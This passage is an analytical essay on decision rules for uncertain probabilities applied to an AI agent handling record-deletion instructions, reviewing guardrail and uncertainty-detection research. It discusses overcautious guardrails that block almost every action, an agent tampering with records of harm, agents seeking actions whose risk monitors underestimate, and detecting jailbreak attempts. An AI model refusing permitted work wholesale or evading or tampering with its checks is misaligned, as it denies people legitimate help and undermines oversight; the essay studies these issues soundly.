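Interval dominance removes the fewest actions. Suppose again that asking has a loss of 0.3 if the instruction is harmless and 1.2 if it is harmful, and that the probability of harm ranges from 1% to 3.5%. Complying is better than asking at every probability in that range. But the expected loss from complying can be as high as 0.315, and the expected loss from asking can be as low as 0.309, so the intervals overlap and interval dominance does not remove asking. An agent can still use interval dominance as a first filter because it is fast. With 100 possible actions, it takes 200 calculations of an upper or lower expected loss, while maximality takes 9,900.

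### What breaks the tie

When a rule permits both complying and refusing, an agent with no other options still has to choose one. It could use its best estimate of the probability, but then it acts like a Bayesian and the range makes no difference. If it assumes the worst case instead, it refuses the 5% instruction after all.

Designers may prefer a fixed default of refusing because leaving the records alone keeps both possibilities open. This default is stricter than the worst-case rule. An agent with this default complies only if every probability in its range supports complying, so the upper probability must be below 10%. The worst-case agent complies if the point nine tenths of the way up the range is below 10%. If the range is 1% to 10.5%, the worst-case agent complies and the agent with the default refuses. With no harmful precedents, the default requires 19 harmless cases before the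 agent complies, compared with 17 under the worst-case rule and 9 for the Bayesian.

The table of losses may also already account for the reason behind the default. A wrongful deletion has a loss of 9 partly because nobody can undo it, so a designer who then adds a default of refusing because deletion is permanent counts that permanence twice.

An agent that complies by default has the opposite fault. It refuses only when the lower probability of harm is above 10%, so under Walley's model it would carry out every kind of instruction until one of that kind did damage.

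When asking has a loss of 0.3, asking by default gives the same choices as the worst-case rule. The agent complies when the whole range is below 3.3%, refuses when the whole range is above 70%, and asks otherwise. A designer who uses a permissive rule must therefore still choose between caution and best estimates when setting the tie-breaker, which determines the rate of over-refusal. That choice matters only when the rule permits more than one action. If a rule such as E-admissibility permits only one, no probability in the range would make a different action best.

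### Elga's two bets

Permissive rules also run into trouble when an agent makes several choices in a row. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers an agent that gives some claim a probability between 10% and 80%. Someone offers it two bets, one straight after the other, and tells it about both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
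- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. An agent with a single probability always takes at least one of them, because A is worth taking below 60% and B is worth taking above 40%. For an agent with the range, some probabilities favor A and others don't, so a permissive rule lets it decline A. It may decline B for the same reason, and so give up a $5 gain it knew was guaranteed.

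The archive agent could face a similar pair of instructions. Suppose deleting a customer's live records does 15 units of good if there is no investigation and 10 units of harm if there is one. Sending a sealed copy to the legal department does 15 units of good if there is an investigation and 10 units of harm if there isn't, because it breaches the customer's privacy needlessly. Carrying out both instructions does 5 units of good in either case, but an agent that considers the instructions one at a time may refuse both.

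Elga argues that attempts to repair the rules fail. A strict rule, such as treating the range as its midpoint of 45%, would prevent the agent from declining both bets. But the agent would also have to value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45. It is hard to see how evidence too vague to support an exact probability could support an exact price.

Another repair is to narrow the range after each choice. An agent that declines A would then consider only probabilities above 60%, and so would accept B. Elga objects that this changes beliefs without evidence. For example, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

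The agent could instead keep its beliefs unchanged and follow a plan to accept Bet B if it declines Bet A. Or it could treat declining both bets as irrational, even though declining either one is acceptable. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B has the same possible payoffs for her whether or not Bet A came first, so Elga concludes that she can't be rationally required to accept B in one situation and free to decline it in the other.

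That objection is weaker for an agent designed by a company. The company cares about the total effect of the agent's choices, so it has a reason to make the agent keep to a plan even if the agent would see no reason to when it makes the second choice.

Levi accepted that an agent may decline both bets, and denied that it must choose by the same probability distribution each time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, tried to show that a rule for ranges can prevent an agent from declining both. Sahlin and Weirich defended the worst-case rule in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has since acknowledged that one kind of rule does forbid declining both bets.

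Whether the worst-case rule prevents the loss depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The expected gain could be as low as −$5 for A alone and −$7.50 for B alone, so an agent that judges each bet in isolation declines both. An agent that looks ahead sees that once it holds A, adding B guarantees $5. It also sees that if it declines A, it will decline B too and get nothing, so it takes both. For the archive agent, this is a reason to judge a task as a whole, because splitting it into separate instructions can make a worst-case agent refuse steps that are safe in combination.

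According to the encyclopedia, ranges could still be the right way to describe beliefs even if no rule for choosing with them were satisfactory. Choices between goods that nobody can rank cause similar problems over time, yet few people conclude that all goods must be comparable. This argument defends credal sets as a theory of belief, but a designer also needs a rule for action.

### Avoiding free information

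Looking ahead helps the worst-case agent with Elga's bets, but it can also give the agent a reason to avoid evidence, as it did with the monitor whose red and green lights nobody had labeled. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show the same effect with a bet that wins 3 if a marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. A fair coin decides which of two urns the marble comes from. Each urn holds ten marbles, and ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Before the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the bet has an expected gain of 1. Afterward, the expected gain could be anything from −1 to 3, so a worst-case agent declines the bet. It would therefore pay any amount below 1 not to learn which urn was picked.

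Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. The doctor knows how common each disease is overall but not how either relates to the neighborhood. They prove that if nothing is known about how an observation relates to the outcome, a plan to ignore the observation has the best worst case. In their numerical example, an event has a probability of 1/3 and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Always predicting that the event won't happen has an expected loss of 1/3. An agent that first updates on the observation and then minimizes its worst-case expected loss ends up tossing a coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2.

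The worst-case rule thus recommends one thing before the observation and another after it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) shows that a plan to ignore the observation can be optimal even when something is known about how the observation relates to the outcome. This holds as long as, for each probability the outcome might have, the credal set includes the possibility that the two are unrelated. A designer can avoid the conflict by choosing the agent's whole policy in advance and not letting the agent reconsider after each observation.

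For an agent that talks to people, the observation is often the answer to a question. The loss of 0.3 for asking was based on the assumption that the answer is true and shows whether the instruction is harmful. Suppose instead that exactly 5% of deletion instructions are harmful, and that when the agent asks for a reason, employees answer either "customer request" or "routine cleanup". Employees with harmful purposes say "customer request" between 20% and 80% of the time. The same range applies to employees with harmless purposes, and the agent doesn't know whether the two groups' rates differ.

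Either answer could then multiply the odds of harm by between 1/4 and 4, so the probability of harm after either answer ranges from 1.3% to 17.4%. If the agent can't ask anything further, its worst-case expected loss is 1.57 for complying and 0.99 for refusing, so it refuses, although it would have complied before asking. As with the lights, it can foresee the refusal, so by its own standard it does better not to ask. If a designer makes it ask anyway, it refuses every instruction. A Bayesian that expects both groups to answer alike still puts the probability of harm at 5% after either answer, so it complies.

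Permissive rules do somewhat better. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality, extended to sequences of choices, always permits an agent to look at free evidence, though it may also permit paying to avoid it. By Good's theorem, an agent who used any single probability function in the credal set to make the next decision would want to look at the evidence. But the functions will recommend different actions afterward, and an agent who uses the whole set can't count on following any particular one. Bradley and Steele conclude that a rule may permit avoiding free evidence but must never require it, and that no rule for ranges can do better.

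The proof leaves open which of the permitted actions the agent will take later. A fixed default removes that uncertainty. If the archive agent always refuses when its rule permits both actions, it knows that it will refuse after either answer, so complying now without asking is better under every probability in its set. A default of refusing can therefore bring back the aversion to questions along with the extra refusals.

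An agent can avoid the problem by asking questions whose answers it knows how to interpret. Suppose it asks a company lawyer who, like the earlier monitors, is right 90% of the time. The agent refuses if the lawyer reports an investigation and complies if the lawyer reports none. Its expected loss falls from 0.45 to 0.14, so the question is worth asking if asking it adds a loss of less than 0.31. The range contains only one probability throughout, so the worst-case agent and the Bayesian agree.

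## Guardrails that judge by the worst plausible case

A company can add a guardrail, a separate component that judges each proposed action and can block it, without changing the agent itself. Several recent designs give the guardrail or the agent more than one estimate of the risk and make it act on the worst one. Researchers have tested some of these designs in small simulated environments, where they can measure the harm that caution prevents and the benefits it gives up.

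### A shortlist of theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that starts from a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory assigns a probability to everything the guardrail might observe and to harm from each action. As observations come in, the guardrail uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every theory, and these updated probabilities are called the posterior.

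Suppose the archive's guardrail has four theories about deletion instructions like the one it has just received (the figures are invented):

| Theory | Posterior | Harm according to the theory | Posterior ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are clearing out old files | 0.60 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Some staff misread the retention rules | 0.25 | 5% | 0.29 |
| Some staff are hiding mistakes | 0.10 | 20% | 0.11 |
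| A group is destroying evidence | 0.05 | 60% | 0.05 |

The guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable, keeping a running total of their posterior probabilities. It shortlists a theory if that theory's posterior is at least α times the running total so far, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. It then rejects the action if the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory is above a threshold.

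With a threshold of 10% and an α of 0.2, the shortlist holds the first two theories, the highest probability of harm among them is 5%, and the guardrail allows the deletion. With an α of 0.1, the third theory joins the shortlist and the guardrail rejects the deletion. A guardrail that averaged all four theories would put the probability of harm at 6.9% and allow the deletion.

The posterior therefore determines only which theories make the shortlist. Once on it, a theory with a weight of 5% can block an action as easily as one with 60%. If α is 1, only the most probable theory counts, and as α approaches 0, the shortlist includes every theory that the evidence has not ruled out. The shortlist is a credal set that shrinks as evidence accumulates, because theories that predict badly lose weight and drop off, so the guardrail can avoid the inertia of a completely open mind.

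The guardrail is stricter than the worst-case rule, which also counts the largest expected loss from refusing. It uses only the upper end of the range, like an agent that refuses unless every probability in its range supports complying. The calculation leaves out harm from blocking an action, so in the clinic example the guardrail would turn away the caller who might be an emergency doctor, however much damage that did.

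### The guarantee and its main assumption

The guarantee requires that one theory on the list is true and has a prior above zero. For an acceptable chance of failure δ, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the shortlist at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm given by any shortlisted theory is then never lower than the true probability. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result covers an agent whose own actions affect what it observes.

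The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. If the true theory generates the observations, this number does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, since otherwise people could expect to profit by buying it and selling if it reached that price. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. As long as it doesn't fall that far, the theory stays on the shortlist for any α smaller than a twentieth of the prior, because the running total can't exceed 1.

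If the true theory has a prior of 10% and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α has to be below 0.005. At that level, all four theories in the archive example would make the shortlist, and the guardrail would reject the deletion. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior. A cautious designer will therefore pick a very small α, which lengthens the shortlist and blocks more actions.

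A second version of the guardrail, for independent observations, doesn't need an α. It multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm. In the table, the products are 0.006, 0.0125, 0.02 and 0.03, so the guardrail picks the last theory and again rejects the deletion. This version's guarantee holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give the number needed.

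*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an online forum, focuses on the assumption that the true theory is on the list. The guarantee fails without that assumption. Checking it would mean checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm might arise, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. Suppose no theory in the archive allows for forged erasure requests. Every theory on the shortlist might then put the probability of harm below 1%, and the guardrail would let a forger's instruction through. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth even if the true theory is not on the list, but a theory can be the best available predictor of the observations and still be wrong about harm.

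*CIVeX* (2026) applies a similar rule, with the same kind of assumption, to actions that language agents take with tools, such as changing how long a system keeps its logs. Its verifier calculates a cautious lower estimate of the action's benefit under each of several candidate diagrams of what causes what, and lets the agent act only if none of these estimates is negative. If the true diagram is among the candidates, the probability that the agent acts and does net harm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. Adding diagrams can't raise that probability, because each can only block more actions. However, the probability is measured over all proposals, including blocked ones, so a verifier that approved 10% of proposals could satisfy a 5% limit even if half the actions it approved were harmful.

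A long shortlist can help the guardrail stop an agent with access to records of harm from tampering with them. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of evidence favors either. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt without any earlier example of tampering.

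### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Each of the 10 actions had 10 yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward, and the experiment added random noise to each reward. Ten features allow 1,024 possible lists, and each list was one theory, with equal priors.

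The bandit exploded if a reward exceeded a limit, which ended the episode. The limit was roughly equal to the best action's average reward, so an agent that became better at finding rewards also became more likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues meant this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and also ended early if the guardrail rejected all 10 actions.

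They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several thresholds. One guardrail averaged over the theories, one used the shortlist, and one used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know. They also tested the version designed for independent observations, although the observations in this experiment were not independent.

The all-knowing guardrail prevented nearly all explosions when the threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 10% it allowed many, even though its probabilities were correct. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of an explosion. A threshold that is reasonable for one deletion can therefore be much too high for hundreds.

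The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion at low thresholds and allowed frequent ones at higher thresholds, generally with less reward than the all-knowing guardrail. The shortlist guardrail rejected few actions when α was near 1, and explosions were common. When α was near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at the higher thresholds. The version for independent observations was about as cautious as a shortlist with a low α.

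At middle values of α, the shortlist behaved much like the average, sometimes earning less reward with more explosions and sometimes more reward with fewer. The test therefore does not show that judging by the worst theory separates safe actions from dangerous ones better than averaging does. Changing α mostly affected how much the guardrail rejected, which a designer can also change by moving the threshold.

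The guarantee was little help in choosing α. Each theory had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a guarantee with a 5% chance of failure needs an α below about 0.00005. In a separate run with random actions and no rejections, the shortlist's highest figure exceeded the true probability of harm much more often than guaranteed for larger values of α. But when Bengio and colleagues looked only at actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave a figure that was too low. The overestimates came from the less dangerous actions, so a guardrail can overestimate risk most of the time and still underestimate it for dangerous actions.

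The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit overcaution. Some simple theories predict harm from harmless actions and still fit all the data, however much there is. For example, a theory might predict that deleting the records of any customer in Malta will destroy evidence. If the archive has never deleted such a record, the theory has lost no weight for being wrong about Malta, and it never will if the guardrail blocks every such deletion. One remedy they suggest is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless actions. They also leave open how to calculate the posterior for realistic theories, how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something with a probability, and how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

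### Comparing an answer with silence

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), returns to using a single probability. It argues for an AI that only estimates how likely statements are. Developers would train it to match a Bayesian posterior and never reward it for the effects of its answers, so that it has no incentive to influence events. The same predictor would serve as the guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor would estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the system abstains.

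The guardrail compares these two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the limit applies to how many times greater the odds become. Suppose the designer sets the limit at a tripling of the odds. If the probability of harm is 1% when the system abstains and 5% when it answers, the odds rise by a factor of 5.2 and the guardrail withholds the answer. If the probabilities are 40% and 50%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5 and the guardrail allows the answer.

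Because the guardrail measures the increase over abstaining, it doesn't block an answer for harm that would happen anyway. But the archive agent's losses would rank these two cases in the opposite order, since with a loss of 9 for harm, the blocked answer adds 0.36 to the expected loss and the released one adds 0.9. A limit on log-odds is stricter about harms that are otherwise rare than about harms that are already likely.

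With this guardrail, a dangerous reading of a statement is supposed to raise the predictor's overall probability of harm in proportion to how plausible the reading is. In that respect, the guardrail works like the averaging guardrail in the bandit test rather than searching for the most alarming theory. Any extra caution has to come from lowering the maximum probability of harm it allows.

The rule assumes that abstaining is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues write that the limit needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk, and that a guardrail for an agent's actions needs a conservative default to fall back on. The clinic has no such default, since silence may leave a patient without safe treatment. The designer could count that outcome as harm, but harm is defined as a yes-or-no event, so every harm is treated as equally bad. If the caller is 95% likely to be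 a thief, handing over the list makes some harm 95% likely and refusing makes some harm 5% likely, so the guardrail refuses. It would still refuse if wrongly refusing a doctor caused a loss of 99 instead of 9, although refusing would then have an expected loss of 4.95 and complying only 0.95.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the probability of harm starts at 1%, and each of 30 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, well within the limit. If these increases add, the probability rises to about 17%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on each answer doesn't limit the total. They suggest dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment among the answers, but leave the details to later work. Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides risks. They do not report a test of the guardrail.

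### A driving test with a safe detour

The case for using a set of probabilities under ignorance is clearest when the record contains no accidents. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CreWare and includes a simulated driving test of this kind. A car has to reach a goal on a small grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. A detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The car loses 1 point for each step and 8 points for a crash, which ends the drive, and it earns 40 points for reaching the goal. The short route has an expected reward of 20.4, and the detour always gives 14.

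The agents had to plan from a fixed set of past observations. The data included 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell but between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell, depending on the trial. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

- The first used the observed crash frequency and maximized its average reward.
- The second used the same frequency but judged each route by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes.
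- The third judged routes the same way as the second, but used a range of crash probabilities for each cell and assumed the worst within it.

The ranges came from a likelihood cut-off of 15%. If a cell had no crashes on record, its crash probability could be as high as 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

The first agent crashed in 27% of its drives and had an average reward of 19.1. The second avoided the hazard once the data contained enough crashes. Until then it estimated the crash probability as zero, so even the worst 10% of its predicted outcomes included no crash, and it drove into the hazard. Crash-free data is common, since eight visits to a hazard cell have a 43% chance of passing without a crash. The third agent took the detour in every trial and never crashed.

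On a larger map, where the short route crashed in about 13% of drives, the second agent needed far more data. With 90 observations of each hazard cell, it still crossed the hazard in 73% of trials, and it was safe only with 167 or more. The agent with ranges took the detour from the first observation onward.

The perfect record depended on two separate choices. The range protected the car while the hazard was poorly known. Once the data established a crash probability near 10%, the car still took the detour because it focused on the worst 10% of outcomes, although the short route was better on average. This caution reduced the average reward from 20.4 to 14 on the small map and from 169.4 to 164 on the large one.

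The test also used a weak baseline, an agent that concludes the risk is exactly zero when it has recorded no crashes. A Bayesian agent starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior would instead put a cell's crash probability at 33% after one safe visit and 10% after eight. If it judged routes by their worst 10% of outcomes, it would have taken the detour in those cases too. The result is good evidence against inferring zero risk from a record with no crashes, but weaker evidence that avoiding this mistake requires a set of probabilities.

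The grid also made caution easier because it had a safe detour. Refusing an instruction may not be safe, for example when the law requires a company to erase the records. Even in the test, the detour looked safe only because the agent had so much data on it. With 1,000 crash-free observations per cell, the worst-case chance of a crash on the detour was 4.6%. Löhr and colleagues point out that with too few observations, the worst-case agent would no longer prefer the detour. An agent that judges by the worst case therefore needs good evidence about the effects of refusing as well as complying.

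Another of their simulations comes closer to this situation. A hospital can send a patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty is 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis and 8 for putting a healthy patient in intensive care, so no choice is safe for everyone. The training data had very few examples of one unusual form of sepsis. Compared with a system that used its best estimates, CreWare reduced the average penalty for the worst outcomes from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the average penalty over all patients from 1.63 to 1.97.

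Löhr and colleagues also applied the same decision rule to ranges from a different method, which used the spread of predictions from ten neural networks. The average cost was about three times that of the best-estimate system, and nearly every patient went to intensive care, which is the medical equivalent of refusing every instruction. CreWare was less wasteful because its ranges were wide mainly for patients unlike those in the training data. With 30 examples of the unusual sepsis instead of 6, most of the difference between the methods disappeared.

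### Infra-Bayesian agents

The worst-case agents in the previous section could change their minds in ways they would have objected to beforehand, such as choosing to comply before seeing an unlabeled red or green light and refusing after seeing it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, has an update rule that prevents this. When an observation rules out some possibilities, an ordinary agent deletes them. An infra-Bayesian agent records how well its plan would have done in them and adds that value to each member of the set before looking for the worst case.

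After a red light, an infra-Bayesian agent therefore also counts what would have happened under green. Refusing on red and complying on green has an expected loss of up to 1.4, if green means harmful, compared with 0.45 for complying whatever the color, so the agent sticks to its plan of complying even after seeing red.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agents of this kind, built for simple problems without long-term planning. When the set had one member, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian, as it should.

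In Aryal and colleagues' first test of the worst-case rule, agents chose between two actions. The first gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process picked new values at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second action, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would not have switched even if the first had kept giving more reward. The Bayesian agents that did worse had started certain of one extreme pair of values, and the researchers note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second action.

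In a second test, one action gave 1 point with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the action more likely to give a point also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and planned for whichever kind of world was worse. The Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 99% or 1% that they were in a risky world. The table shows each agent's regret, which is how far its expected reward fell below that of the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

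| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, it kept choosing the action with the lower reward. Counting each catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 points, it gave up about 39 points per run there to avoid an average loss of about 15.

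In the risky worlds, the worst-case rule had the same figures as the Bayesian that expected 99% of worlds to be risky, consistent with the earlier result that the rule can act like a pessimistic prior. A much less pessimistic prior would probably have been enough. The regret figures imply that the trap went off on about 1% of pulls, so a Bayesian that considered the two kinds of world equally likely would expect each pull to lose about 5 points from the trap and gain only 0.4. It would also have avoided the trap, and in mostly safe worlds it would have given up about as many points by doing so.

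## Measuring ignorance and conflict inside language models

A language model does not produce a belief function or a set of probabilities by default, so an agent that uses either needs another way to get the numbers. At each step, the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into a single probability distribution. If that distribution gives "harmful" a probability of 50%, the figure could reflect known risk, ignorance or conflict. Several groups tried in 2026 to distinguish these cases. Others tested whether the probabilities that models state match the choices they make.

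### Evidence for and against each token

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EUQ, a method that calculates a conflict score and an ignorance score from a model's final layer. The researchers tested it on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. EUQ needs no extra training, but the user needs the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide.

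The final layer takes a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies them by weights to get a score for each token. EUQ treats each feature as evidence for some tokens and against others. Many ways of dividing the evidence would fit the same scores, so EUQ uses the one that makes the individual weights of evidence as small as possible.

A weight of evidence *e* in favor of a token becomes a mass of 1 − exp(−*e*) on that token, and a weight against it becomes a mass on "any other token". The rest stays uncommitted. For example, a weight of 1.61 gives a mass of 0.8. Under Dempster's rule, weights for the same token add if they are all in favor or all against, so two features that each give a mass of 0.8 together give 0.96. EUQ combines all the favorable evidence into one mass function and all the unfavorable evidence into another. The conflict score is the conflict mass between the two.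 The ignorance score is the total mass, summed over all tokens, that the unfavorable evidence leaves uncommitted. An answer's scores are averages over its tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", and the features give a mass of 0.8 for "yes" and 0.8 against it. The conflict score is 0.64, the same as for the two monitors that contradicted each other, and the ignorance score is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. With no evidence, conflict would be 0 and ignorance would be 2.

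The ignorance score counts only evidence against tokens. By the formula alone, a model with overwhelming evidence for "yes" and none against "no" would therefore also score 2. EUQ largely avoids this case by centering the weights, so that a feature that favors some tokens must count against others.

The frame here is the list of possible next tokens, so conflict means that the features support different tokens. This is separate from whether an instruction would do harm.

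### Which failures the scores detect

Huang and colleagues tested how well the scores could pick out faulty answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over four models and four kinds of failure, the AUROC was 0.812 for conflict, 0.783 for ignorance and 0.707 for the best existing method. If the scores of faulty and correct answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between their averages would misclassify about 27% of answers with the conflict score and 35% with the existing method.

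| Kind of failure | Conflict | Ignorance | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, such as reporting an object that is not in the picture | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| Attempts to elicit harmful output | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
| Pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred pictures or ones in the style of an oil painting | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |

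The results partly match the measures' names. Ignorance did best on unfamiliar inputs, and conflict did better than ignorance on hallucinations. But conflict mainly detected hallucinations about whether an object was present. Averaged over the four models, its AUROC was 0.89 on questions about an object's presence and only 0.57 on questions about how objects related to each other.

The gain over existing methods was smallest, at 0.005, for attempts to elicit harmful output. The existing method for this category, HiddenDetect, detects signs inside the model that it is about to refuse. Even this comparison is weak evidence about harm, because 1,800 of the category's 2,800 items were ordinary pictures with a wrong label written on them. On a larger model with 72 billion parameters, HiddenDetect scored much higher, at 0.854, than the measures of conflict (0.640) and ignorance (0.659).

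On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, conflict had an AUROC of 0.920 for open-ended attacks and 0.997 for attacks with a fixed set of answers. For the category as a whole it was only 0.535, barely better than chance, probably because one kind of prompt produces higher scores than the other whether or not the answer is faulty. If so, an agent that receives both kinds would need a separate threshold for each.

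The larger model's results also weaken the general finding. Conflict had an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.728 for HiddenDetect, so it had lost most of its advantage. On unfamiliar inputs, ignorance scored 0.714, slightly below conflict and below a simple measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities were. Huang and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with those for smaller models, but the link between ignorance and unfamiliar inputs was less consistent than that suggests.

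EUQ's best practical feature is its speed. Generating one answer took 0.1 seconds per example, and the conflict score added about 0.001 seconds. Methods that ask a model the same question ten times and compare the answers took about 0.9 seconds.

These scores can help an agent decide whether to trust its own answer, but they do not measure the probability that a request is harmful. When attacks asked for harmful content, a separate classifier judged the model's responses, and a refusal counted as correct. A good uncertainty score should therefore be low when the model firmly refuses an obviously harmful request. An archive agent that refused whenever its conflict score was high would be using the wrong measure to judge harm.

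### What evidential deep learning measures

*Evidential deep learning*, an older approach that Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each possible answer instead of a probability. With two answers, these amounts work like counts of past cases. Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters of a Beta distribution, so evidence of 3 for harmful and 5 for harmless corresponds to Beta(4, 6). The uncommitted mass, which measures the network's ignorance, is 2 divided by the sum of the two parameters, here 2/10 = 0.2.

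If the network counted cases, this would be the width of the range in Walley's model, 2 ÷ (*n* + 2), and it would shrink as data accumulated. The main criticism of evidential deep learning is that the network doesn't count anything. It learns to output whatever amounts of evidence minimize a penalty on its training examples, and each example contains only an input and the right answer, with no record of how much evidence there was.

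Suppose half the instructions of some kind are harmful, and the training penalty is the expected squared distance between the truth (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and a rate drawn from the network's Beta distribution. If the distribution has a mean of 0.5, the average penalty is 0.25 plus its variance, which is 0.333 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.251 for Beta(100, 100). Higher evidence values narrow the distribution and lower the penalty, so training pushes the network's reported ignorance toward zero, whether it saw four such instructions or 4,000.

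Designers prevent this by adding a second penalty for evidence in favor of the wrong answer. The amount of evidence the model reports then settles at the level where the two penalties balance. Both penalties apply to every example, so a thousand times more data multiplies both by a thousand without changing the balance. The reported ignorance therefore depends on how strongly the designer weights the second penalty, and it doesn't fall as the data grows. In Bayesian inference, by contrast, the prior counts only once, so enough data eventually outweighs it.

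A score that doesn't measure the amount of evidence may still be useful if it tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on small networks that recognize handwritten digits or traffic signs, using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Evidential deep learning's scores did tend to be higher for the clothing, with an AUROC of 0.802 for both networks, well above chance. But it was the weakest of the methods compared, as groups of five separately trained networks reached 0.985 and 0.969, and EUQ's ignorance score reached 0.995 for both.

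Huang and colleagues point out two differences between EUQ and evidential deep learning. EUQ avoids the training problem because it uses an existing model unchanged. It can also assign mass to any set of answers, while evidential deep learning assigns mass only to single answers and the whole frame, so it has no separate measure of conflict.

EUQ has a version of the same problem. A model's probability for a token depends only on the difference between the evidence for it and the evidence against it. A weight of 2 for and 0 against gives the same probability as 5 for and 3 against, yet the second case has much more conflict. Because training rewarded only the probabilities, it gave the model no reason to distinguish these cases. EUQ chooses small weights by convention. Whether the resulting number should be called "conflict" depends on how well it predicts mistakes, and on the larger model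 it predicted them only slightly better than existing methods.

### Several versions of one model

Researchers can also build a credal set from different versions of the same model. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, did this with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. They trained five adapters for each model and task, varying the settings and the sample of training data. Each answer's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the adapters give it.

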